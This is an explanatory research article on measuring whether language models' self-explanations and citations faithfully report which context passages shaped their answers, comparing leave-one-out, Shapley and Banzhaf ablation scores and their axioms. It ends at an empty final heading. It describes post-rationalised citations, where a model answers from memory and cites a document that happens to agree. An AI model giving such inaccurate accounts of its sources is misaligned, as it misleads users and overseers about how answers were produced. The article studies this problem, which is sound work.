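# Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores as ground truth for the faithfulness of model self-explanations

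## Checking what a model says its answer relied on

Large language models often answer from text supplied with the question, called the context. This can be a contract that a user pastes in, web pages that a search tool adds, or passages that a retrieval program fetches from a database (retrieval-augmented generation). Many products also have the model state what in the context its answer relied on. This statement is called a self-explanation. It can be a citation after a sentence, a list of passages, or a closing line that names the sources.

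In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told models to end each answer with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and listed the information the answer depended on, or said "none". This line matters most when the user has already suggested an answer, because the model's answer looks the same whether or not the suggestion influenced it. The model's agreement is a second opinion if it would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if it gave the answer only because the user did.

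The faithfulness of a self-explanation is the degree to which it matches what in fact produced the answer. To check it, researchers remove parts of the context, run the model again and measure how the answer changes. The main rules for turning these changes into a score for each part are leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf. They can give different results for the same model and answer, so a self-explanation may count as faithful under one rule but not another.

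### Plausible, correct, faithful

An explanation can sound right and cite text that supports the answer, yet misreport where the answer came from. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In one of its thought experiments, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. An explanation that measurably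 helps users is therefore not necessarily faithful, and the benefit is no evidence that it is. Explanations can also mislead users, as in studies cited by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) in *From Plausible to Actionable*, where people found models' explanations persuasive when the answers were wrong.

Citation correctness is easier to check than faithfulness because it depends only on whether the cited text supports the answer. But a correct citation can still be unfaithful, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the context holds one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and correctly cites the first document. It may have relied on that document, or it may have known the answer from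 its training and cited a document that happened to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as an assumption that still lacks verification.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, inserted them without any surrounding facts into other documents, and asked the questions again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it. So citations often follow surface matches between words. The test is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because it did not remove the text that might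 have produced them.

Terminology varies between papers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it helped cause it. That paper applied the contributive kind to training data, and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the context. A source can be contributive without being corroborative, as when a model misreads a passage and states something false that nothing in the context supports. Wallat and colleagues would not call a citation of that passage faithful, because their definition requires both support and causal influence. Removal tests measure only causal influence, so by that standard a self-explanation that names the misread passage is faithful, even though its citation is incorrect.

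*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) measured these properties separately. It tested a small model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.53% of them correctly, while its citations scored 71.55% on average for agreement with the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. The model often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. The paper tested influence in a single worked example, which asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly called both American and cited exactly the two listed documents. Removing the ten documents one at a time showed that one of the two cited documents had only weak influence, and that seven uncited ones shifted the output. This result calls for some caution because the influence score averaged 0.97 out of a maximum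 of 1. Almost any removal changed the wording nearly completely, so the scores for weak and strong influence differed only slightly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a rival definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. One such input is the same question with a passage removed, so the two approaches overlap, but related inputs can also differ in many other ways.

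### The test in four steps

Reading the output cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers experiment on the model:

1. Split the context into segments. A context segment is any unit that one can remove and score, such as a sentence, a passage, a document or a user's hint.
2. Ablate. An ablation is a new run of the model with some of the segments missing.
3. Score each segment by how the model's support for its original answer changed across the ablations.
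4. Compare the scores with what the self-explanation named.

Studies differ in what text they remove and how. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences as segments and deleted them. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) had models list the words that mattered most for a classification, such as whether a film review was positive. They replaced those words with a redaction marker, because deleting them can leave ungrammatical text unlike the model's usual input. They then had the model classify the redacted text in a new chat session so that the earlier conversation could not affect the result.

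Let N be the set of all n segments and S the set of segments that remain after an ablation. The value function v(S) measures how strongly the model supports its original answer when only the segments in S are present. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the model still gives that answer and 0 otherwise. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the log probability that the model assigns to its original response.

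The marginal contribution of a segment i to a set S is the change in v when i joins S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A segment has a marginal contribution to each set of other segments it could join, and these contributions can differ. Segments interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present.

In the last step, the researcher judges the self-explanation using the scores, or a set of segments chosen from them, as ground truth. Zhou and colleagues count two kinds of error. An omission leaves out a segment that influenced the answer, and a false attribution names one that did not. Madsen and colleagues note that the real ground truth about a model's reasoning is out of reach, because the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. Ablation scores are a substitute based on the model's behaviour. A passage can reinforce an answer inside the model without changing it, and Zhou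 and colleagues state that their label "non-influential" does not rule this out.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical and consider removal tests unreliable for language models. Removing words can cause odd behaviour such as refusals, and repeated runs of the same input can give different outputs. A model may also keep giving its answer from memory after the relevant words are gone. They concede that this last behaviour can count against an explanation, because if the answer stays the same after everything the explanation named is removed, the explanation seems to have been wrong. But the explanation may have been faithful if another passage contained the same fact, and a single ablation cannot distinguish these two cases.

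### Three rules for scoring a segment

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) observes that there are "many notions of what makes a source important", each leading to a different score. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are all based on marginal contributions, but they differ in which ones they use and how they weight them.

The leave-one-out score of a segment is its marginal contribution to the full context, the amount by which v falls when that segment alone is missing:

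LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

It takes n + 1 evaluations of the model, one for the full context and one for each missing segment.

The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of a segment over all orders in which the segments could be added, starting from an empty context:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other segments, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the segments in S come before i.

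The Banzhaf value is the average marginal contribution of a segment over all sets of the other segments, each counted equally:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the same 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets as before. With four segments, each segment can be added to eight possible sets of the other three. Banzhaf gives each set a weight of 1/8. Shapley gives 1/4 to the empty set, 1/4 to the set of all three others, and 1/12 to each of the remaining six.

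The two averages come from game theory, where the segments were players and v(S) was what a group of players could achieve together. Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Banzhaf introduced his in 1965 to measure influence in weighted voting, as *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) recounts. Researchers have since applied both to language models. Nematov and colleagues computed Shapley values for retrieved documents, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) applied Banzhaf values to prompts with four fields, few enough to try all sixteen combinations. The two values satisfy different sets of formal conditions, or axioms, and much of the argument over which value to use is about these axioms.

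The choice between leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores would not matter if segments did not interact. If a segment adds the same amount to v whatever else is present, all three scores equal that amount, because each is an average of the segment's marginal contributions. Real contexts sometimes come close to this. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Jacovi and Goldberg found that methods that highlight important words, and the tests that erase those words, rely on this sort of independence. They listed it as an assumption of the field but declined to endorse it.

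### A case with four passages

There is good reason to doubt the assumption for retrieved text. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that content helpful for an answer may appear in several retrieved documents, in the same or different words. *MaxShapley* (2025) starts from the observation that the sources behind a generated answer both overlap and complement one another. A context needs at least four passages to show both patterns and also include a passage that contributes nothing.

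Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. Passage A, from a review, names the director as Ingrid Solberg. Passage B, from a festival programme, names her too. Passage C gives Solberg's birthplace as Bergen. Passage D describes the festival's car park. The model answers "Bergen". Suppose also that it knows nothing about Solberg from training and does not guess, so that it needs both the name and the birthplace. (A real model might well guess "Bergen" from C alone.) Then

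v(S) = 1 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

Six of the sixteen possible sets of passages have the value 1: A and C, B and C, or all three, each with or without D.

The model now has to say which passages it relied on. We want to know which of three possible self-explanations is faithful: "C", "A and C", or "A, B and C". All three are plausible, and every passage they name states a fact that the answer uses.

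The case for "C" is that it is the only passage whose removal alone would stop the model from giving its answer. If A or B is removed, the other still supplies the name. But C is not enough on its own, and a reader who followed the citation would find a birthplace with no link to the film. "A and C" fixes this, since the two passages together yield the answer and neither is superfluous. However, B and C also yield the answer, and v would have the same values whether the model took the name from A and ignored B or did the opposite. All three rules use only v, so each must give A and B equal scores. "A, B and C" matches those equal scores and lists every passage that makes a difference in some combination, but it includes one the model could have done without.

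The scores disagree because A's effect depends on whether B is present. Adding A to C alone raises v from 0 to 1, but adding it to B and C changes nothing. Leave-one-out tests A only in the full context, where B makes it redundant. Shapley and Banzhaf values also count the combinations in which B is absent and A makes the difference. The scores use the same values of v and differ only in which comparisons count as reliance, so no fact about the model can settle which is right.

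D never changes v, so an explanation that names D is wrong under all three rules, as is one that leaves out C. The rules differ on A and B. If any score above zero counts as reliance, a model that writes "C" is right by leave-one-out but has omitted two passages by Shapley and Banzhaf. A model that writes "A, B and C" has made two false attributions by leave-one-out and no error by Shapley or Banzhaf.

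## How an answer is scored when parts of the context are removed

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores all take the value function v as given. If v measures the wrong thing, the scores will too, whichever axioms they satisfy. In the film example, v was 1 if the model still answered "Bergen" and 0 otherwise. With a real model, researchers have to decide what to replace a removed segment with and how to measure support for the answer. They also have to account for random sampling, the order of the segments, and what the model knows without any context.

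### Deleting or masking

Researchers either delete a segment or replace it with a placeholder symbol. Deletion can leave a pronoun without the noun it refers to, and it moves all later text to an earlier position. A placeholder keeps the remaining text in position, but the model may never have seen that symbol in training.

Delaunay (2026) compared deletion with masking in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* The paper audits decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. In one test, a model with 0.8 billion parameters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Delaunay ranked the words by estimated Shapley value, removed the top-ranked ones and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The average fall was 0.664 with deletion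 and 0.598 with masking.

Randomly chosen words showed the opposite pattern. Deleting them lowered the probability by 0.195, and masking them lowered it by 0.297, so the placeholders disturbed the model even when the words they replaced mattered little. The gap between important and random words, which an attribution score has to detect, was 0.47 with deletion and 0.30 with masking, which makes deletion the better choice, at least for this model.

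### Prompts unlike the training data

Deletion can also produce prompts unlike any in the model's training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the output on such a prompt shows how the model extrapolates and may reveal little about the role of the missing text. They therefore make "validity" a condition of faithfulness, meaning that the model must have been trained on the kind of ablated input that the test uses.

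*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from medical imaging. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would have credited those irrelevant parts with the tumour diagnosis. The paper measures this missingness bias by how much the overall frequencies of the predicted classes shift between intact and ablated inputs.

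Sridhar and colleagues also found that the bias depends strongly on what fraction of the input is missing. Leave-one-out removes one segment at a time, so its prompts stay close to the original. Shapley gives every set size the same total weight, including nearly empty contexts, and when there are many segments, Banzhaf relies mostly on contexts missing about half of them. The objection therefore counts more against Shapley and Banzhaf scores than against leave-one-out. It probably also counts less against removing whole documents than against removing words, since a prompt with nine retrieved documents is as normal as one with ten.

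Researchers have tried filling the gaps with realistic text, retraining the model and changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that predictions on ablated inputs match those on intact ones. On the brain scans, MCal cut the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while retraining cut it to 0.0007. Sridhar and colleagues also tested MCal on medical exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

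Using MCal to check self-explanations has a drawback because MCal is fitted to keep the model's prediction unchanged after ablation, while attribution measures how ablation changes that prediction. MCal applies the same correction to every input with the same share missing, so it should mostly cancel a general lean towards one answer and preserve the effects of particular passages, but it could remove some real effects. It also requires access to the model's output scores and risks overfitting when there are many possible answers, as in free text.

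Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs propose training the model on ablated inputs from the start. They trained their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to restore text in which random tokens (words or pieces of words) were masked. The model learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position", so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and are not trained on text with such gaps. The loss in ability seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

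This answers the objection well for models that have not yet been trained, but it does not help with a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model, whose scores may not apply to the old one. It also supports masking but not deletion. Steerling's own scores for input words come from a gradient method, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the mask to the actual word, so they are not a direct test of ablation scores.

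### Scoring the old answer or a new one

Once the prompt is ready, a researcher can measure the probability that the model assigns to the original answer. This requires no new text and detects changes too small to alter the answer. But it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also ties v to one wording, so v understates the model's support for an answer it would now phrase differently. A long answer can also be scored token by token. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes a separate Shapley value for each pair of a document and an output token.

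The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. Checking for an exact match works for short answers such as "Bergen". For longer answers, *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) converts both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes their cosine similarity. The paper tested this on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a segment, and a symptom scored highly if removing it lowered the similarity. Embedding similarity is a rough measure, since "She was born in Bergen" and "She was born in Oslo" can have similar embeddings although only one gives the original answer.

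A second language model can also grade each new answer. In *MaxShapley*, however, two answers that meant the same to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Grades for identical inputs hardly varied, so the difference came from the wording, and repeating the grading would not remove it. A passage that only changes the answer's wording could therefore get a large score.

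### When every run gives a different answer

Language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs with the same segments can give different values of v. Naudot and colleagues worked out how this randomness affects three of the Shapley value's axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty context. Symmetry requires equal scores for segments that make equal contributions to every set. The null-segment axiom requires a score of zero for a segment that never changes v.

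Efficiency fails if the researcher reruns the model each time a set of segments comes up. Suppose the context has two segments, A and C, and A is added first. A's contribution is v({A}) − v(∅), and C's is v({A, C}) − v({A}). The two v({A}) terms should cancel, but if the first run for {A} gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.6, the contributions add up to 0.2 less than they should. These errors average out over many repetitions, but the scores from any one repetition will usually not add up to the total.

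Symmetry and the null-segment axiom still hold because they are conditional. Under the null-segment axiom, a segment scores zero if adding it never changes the measured value. Naudot and colleagues do not assume that this condition is likely to be met in practice.

To handle the model's randomness, Naudot and colleagues use caching. They run the model once for each set of segments, store the result and reuse it. All three axioms then hold exactly for the stored values. Caching also cuts the number of runs for n segments from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten segments. Averaging several new runs each time a set comes up makes the scores more stable but does not restore the efficiency axiom. Storing one average per set and reusing it would restore it. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

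Even with caching, a passage with no real influence can get a small score, which matters more for checking self-explanations than the problem caching fixes. For example, the stored values for {A, C} and {A, C, D} come from separate random runs, so they can differ by chance even if D, the passage about the festival's car park, has no influence. The null-segment axiom still holds for the stored values, but it doesn't guarantee D a score of zero, because D is no longer a null segment in those values. *MaxShapley* ran into this problem even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Several methods gave tiny scores to irrelevant sources, so the researchers set all scores below 0.05 to zero for the methods they compared with their own. Judging a self-explanation requires a similar cut-off, and the efficiency axiom doesn't determine what it should be.

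Randomness matters less when v is the probability of a fixed answer. Delaunay's decision models returned exactly the same numbers each time they received the same input.

### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

Even a precisely measured probability leaves open which scale to use. Suppose a context has two segments, and the model gives its original answer with these probabilities:

| Segments present | Probability | Log-probability (base 10) |
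|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | −2 |
| Either one alone | 0.1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

In probability, each segment adds 0.09 to the empty context and 0.9 when the other segment is present. Leave-one-out uses only the second figure, so each segment scores 0.9. Shapley and Banzhaf average the two figures, so each segment scores 0.495. Each segment multiplies the probability by ten whether or not the other is present, so it adds 1 in base-10 log-probability, and all three rules give it a score of 1. The segments therefore interact strongly in probability but not at all in log-probability, although the model's behavior is the same.

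A third scale is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use in ContextCite. It is infinite when p is 1, so researchers clip the probability to just below 1. With a limit of 0.9999, leave-one-out gives each segment in the example 4.95 (again in base 10), while Shapley and Banzhaf give 3.00. With a limit of 0.999, the scores are 3.95 and 2.50. The interaction therefore reappears on this scale, and its size depends on an arbitrary limit. The ranking of segments may be less sensitive to that choice, since rankings hardly changed in Delaunay's tests when the clipping threshold varied from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

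If a segment adds nothing on one scale, it adds nothing on any other scale that rises with probability. In the film example, A is therefore redundant on all of these scales when B and C are present, and changing the scale cannot remove that interaction. The leave-one-out ranking also stays the same, because leave-one-out compares every v(N \ {i}) with the same v(N). Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can change, because they average differences from different parts of the scale. Under all three rules, a fixed cut-off for reliance means something different on each scale.

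The argument for log-odds is that probabilities change little near 1, even when much of the evidence is removed. Delaunay describes a patient note with two warning signs, each enough to make the case urgent. Removing one might lower the log-odds (here in natural logarithms) from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Near zero, however, logarithmic scales exaggerate small changes in probability. A segment that raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand gets as much credit in log-probability as one that raises it from 0.01 to 1, although in the first case the model would almost never give the answer, with or without the segment.

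Delaunay's audit shows both effects. Delaunay told decision models to label a routine patient note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", so the correct attribution was known in advance. Some rules required any one of two or three words, and others required two words together. For the cases where the models obeyed the rule, Delaunay computed a Shapley-based interaction score for pairs of words, which is negative if either word is enough and positive if both are needed. Delaunay then checked whether the scores identified the right words and the right relationship between them.

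| Planted rule | Correct in probability | Correct in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92.0% |

Log-odds did better than probability when one word was enough and the probability was already near its maximum. It did worse when both words were necessary, because the logarithm magnified small fluctuations near zero. Each row has fewer than 30 cases, so the 8-point loss in the last row is only about two cases, while the gain for three words is nine cases.

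The scale mattered much less for finding which individual words had influence. When any one word was enough, estimated Shapley values ranked all the planted words at the top on both scales. When both words were necessary, the estimates found 100% of the planted words in probability and 98.1% in log-odds. So a self-explanation that only lists its sources may get the same verdict on either scale, while one that says how the sources worked together may get different verdicts.

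Tests of attribution scores depend on the scale too. On natural text, Delaunay removed the words that each version ranked highest. The log-odds version did significantly better when the test measured the fall in log-odds, but the versions did not detectably differ when it measured the fall in probability. Such a test cannot establish which scale is correct, because its result depends on the scale used to measure the fall.

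The choice between probability and log-odds should depend on the kind of claim in the self-explanation. "My answer depended on this passage" most naturally means that the answer would have been different without the passage, which probability measures directly. Log-odds are a better fit for a claim that a passage provided strong evidence, because a passage can provide evidence even if the answer would have been the same without it.

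### The order of the segments

The notation v(S) treats the context as a set, but a language model reads it in order, and the order can affect the answer. *MaxShapley* reports an order effect in a model that judged how well sources supported an answer. On 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources each, agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. The researchers then shuffled the sources before each call so that none would benefit from its position.

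*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) requires v to be the same for every order of the passages. To guarantee this, it trains a separate network that processes each passage on its own, adds up the results and predicts from the sum how useful the set will be. But the scores then describe this network's predictions, while a self-explanation is about what the answering model did with the passages in a particular order.

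It is simpler to keep the remaining segments in their original order, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* does by always listing documents from most to least relevant. But this can hide effects that depend on order. *OrdShap* (2025) gives a toy example in which someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves have value only as a left-right pair. In the original order, no hat follows the bag, whichever items are removed, so every Shapley value is zero. *OrdShap* also varies the order, which shows that the hats and the bag would have mattered in other positions.

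For a self-explanation, zero is the right score here, because the user wants to know what influenced this answer and the hats did not influence it. Varying the order tests whether a passage could have mattered elsewhere in the prompt, which is useful for finding out whether a model ignored the passage because of its position.

### What the model knows without the context

Shapley's original theory sets v(∅) to zero, since a group with no players achieves nothing. But a language model can still answer without context, so Naudot and colleagues measure v(∅) by running the model without the segments, and interpret efficiency relative to that baseline. Subtracting v(∅) from every value of v, as *MaxShapley* does for its judge's grades, does not affect the three scores because the marginal contributions stay the same.

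The size of v(∅) still matters. In Wallat and colleagues' example about the capital of Germany, a model that knows the answer may say "Berlin" almost every time with no documents at all. Then v(N) − v(∅) is close to zero, and so is the sum of the documents' Shapley values. A correct citation of the document that names Berlin would count as a false attribution.

But v(∅) can be low even when the model knows the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests models with one context that has enough information to answer and another that doesn't, and they are supposed to answer only in the first case. A correct answer in the second may indicate that the model used stored knowledge. A model that follows this policy will say "I don't know" when the context is empty, even if it knows the answer. If adding almost any passage then leads it to answer from memory, even an irrelevant passage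 gets credit.

An odd response to an empty context mainly distorts Shapley scores. With n segments, the comparison with the empty context has a weight of 1/n in a segment's Shapley value and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in its Banzhaf value. For ten segments, these weights are 1/10 and 1/512. Leave-one-out doesn't use v(∅), the value of the empty context, when there is more than one segment.

### Scoring support without ablation

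*MaxShapley* avoids most of these choices by not running the answering model again. A judge model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources I is then

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max over i in I of sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives to key point j, and wⱼ is the weight of that point. Each key point counts only its best source, so a second source with the same information adds nothing. Once the judge has given its scores, a program can compute exact Shapley values by sorting them, with no further calls to a model.

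Suppose the model in the film example had written that the director was Ingrid Solberg and that she was born in Bergen. This answer has two key points, each with a weight of one half. A and B fully support the first, so they share its credit and get 0.25 each. C fully supports the second and gets 0.5, and D gets nothing.

The paper tested this on about 300 questions from three benchmarks, with six sources per question. The scores agreed well with human labels of which sources were relevant. Computing them took less than 6% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by generating and grading a new answer for every subset of sources. The two sets of Shapley values ranked sources similarly on two benchmarks and less similarly on the third.

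This may be a better value function than one based on ablation for paying publishers, which is the paper's purpose. But it is a poor ground truth for faithfulness because it measures a source's support for the answer, not its influence on the model. Agreement with human relevance labels does not show that it measures influence, since those labels also describe support.

The formula also cannot represent passages that the model needs together, though it can represent passages that overlap. In a sum of this kind, a source never contributes more because another source is present. The formula gives C half of the full value on its own, but in the film example the model could not answer from C alone.

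## The axioms, and the formula that contains all three rules

A scoring rule φ turns a value function v into one score φᵢ(v) for each segment i. An axiom is a condition that these scores must meet for every possible v, not only for the v measured on one prompt. A short list of axioms can exclude every rule but one, so researchers usually justify the Shapley or Banzhaf value by its axioms.

Shapley's own list began with the assumption that the scores depend only on v, which modern versions leave out. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) remarks that this assumption looks bizarre today, because people now treat a game and its v as the same thing. But it makes the process that produced v irrelevant to the scores, so no rule based on v can show whether the model in the film example took the director's name from passage A or passage B.

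### What each axiom requires

Linearity relates the scores for different value functions on the same segments. For any value functions v and w and any numbers a and b,

φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w)

Additivity, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), is a special case of linearity. It is useful when the value function is a sum. For example, the log-probability of a fixed answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so under a linear rule a passage's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens.

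Symmetry requires φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, as with passages A and B in the film example.

A value function v is monotone if adding segments never lowers it. The monotonicity axiom requires that no segment has a negative score when v is monotone. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger version, in which a segment that never lowers v cannot have a negative score, even if other segments lower v. That version is more useful for real contexts, where some passage may well make the original answer less likely.

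The null-segment axiom requires φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. It does not set the scale of the other scores, and a rule that gives every segment zero would satisfy it. The projection axiom does set the scale. It covers value functions without interactions, in which each segment i adds a fixed amount xᵢ:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ xᵢ, summed over the segments i in S

In that case, projection requires φᵢ(v) = xᵢ. The dummy axiom is stronger than both because it requires a score of c for any segment that adds the same amount c to every set, even if the other segments interact with one another.

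Efficiency, as before, is a condition on the sum of the scores:

Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅)

The merging property, also known as 2-efficiency, applies when a researcher joins segments i and j into one segment, so that every ablation keeps both or removes both. It requires the joined segment's score to equal φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v).

### Where the axioms came from

Shapley's 1953 paper used efficiency, symmetry and additivity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* defines efficiency for any set T that contains everything that matters, meaning that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S. The scores in T must add up to v(T). This condition implies the null-segment axiom. In the film example, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D} both contain everything that matters, so the scores in each set must add up to 1, and D, the passage about the car park, must score zero.

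Banzhaf's 1965 voting index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome (Dubey and Shapley, *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, 1979). The Shapley–Shubik index, which applies Shapley's value to voting, instead depends on the number of orders in which a voter is pivotal. According to Béal, Rémila and Solal (*Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, 2014), Owen (1975) and others extended Banzhaf's index to arbitrary value functions.

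Dubey and Shapley also derived the Banzhaf index from four axioms. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) keeps the three standard ones and replaces the fourth with a condition on what happens when two players join. One version of this condition requires only that joining two players never lowers their total score. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) shows that for an additive rule this is equivalent to the merging property. The condition must hold for −v as well as for v, and changing the sign of v changes the sign of every score. Since joining two players never lowers their total for −v, it never raises it for v, so the total must stay the same.

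Casajus also proves that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies both the dummy axiom and the merging property. Linearity and symmetry follow from these two conditions. The result surprised Casajus, who had earlier published a longer list of axioms and stated that none was redundant.

Béal and colleagues single out the Banzhaf value without using an axiom about joining players. They combine the dummy axiom with "strong transfer invariance", under which a player's score stays the same if an amount of value moves from one set containing that player to another. Suppose that in the film example v({A}) rises by 0.12 and v({A, C}) falls by 0.12. A's Banzhaf value does not change, because it weights both sets equally. A's Shapley value rises by 0.02, because the first set has weight 1/4 and the second has weight 1/12.

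### The rules that remain without efficiency

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked which rules satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and projection. They left out efficiency because they were interested in values that describe a player's prospects in a game. Efficiency is a natural requirement for dividing a sum fairly, but less so for that purpose. (A journal published the paper in 1981.)

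For a context with n segments, these four axioms leave exactly the rules of the form

φᵢ(v) = Σ pₛ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other segments, and s is the number of segments in S. The weights pₛ depend only on s, are never negative and add up to 1 over all the sets. Rules of this form are called semivalues. The following steps show how the axioms lead to the formula:

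1. By linearity, a segment's score is a weighted sum of the values v(T) of all sets T.
2. Monotonicity and projection imply the null-segment axiom. Suppose that i is a null segment and v is monotone. Let w be a value function without interactions in which i adds nothing and every other segment adds a large amount. If that amount is large enough, w − v is monotone too. Projection gives i a score of zero in w, so its score in w − v is −φᵢ(v). Monotonicity rules out a negative score in either v or w − v, so φᵢ(v) = 0. Linearity extends this to any v in which i is null, because such a v is the difference of two monotone functions in which i is null.
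3. Consider a value function that is 1 for S and for S ∪ {i}, and 0 for all other sets. Segment i is null here, so its score is zero, and the weights on v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) must cancel out. The score is therefore a weighted sum of marginal contributions.
4. By symmetry, the weight of a set depends only on its size.
5. Let v be 1 if more than k segments are present, and 0 otherwise. Segment i changes v only when it joins exactly k others, so its score is the total weight on sets of size k. Since v is monotone, this weight cannot be negative.
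6. Let v be 1 if i is present, and 0 otherwise. Projection requires a score of 1, so the weights must add up to 1.

Without symmetry, a rule can still weight marginal contributions, but the weight may depend on which segments are in S, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes. Such a rule can be efficient. Suppose a researcher adds the film passages in the order C, A, B, D and credits each with the change in v when it arrives. A gets 1 and the others get 0, although B contains the same information as A. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) calls rules based on a chosen mix of orders "random-order values". The Shapley value is the random-order value that weights every order equally.

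Monotonicity is easy to overlook because some papers leave it out. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) defines semivalues as rules that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency, and its version of the theorem doesn't require non-negative weights. With two segments, a rule could then give a weight of 2 to a segment's contribution when the other is present and −1 to its contribution when the other is absent. If either segment alone is enough for the answer, this rule gives both a score of −1 although neither ever lowers v, so it would be useless for checking a self-explanation.

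### One formula for contexts of any length

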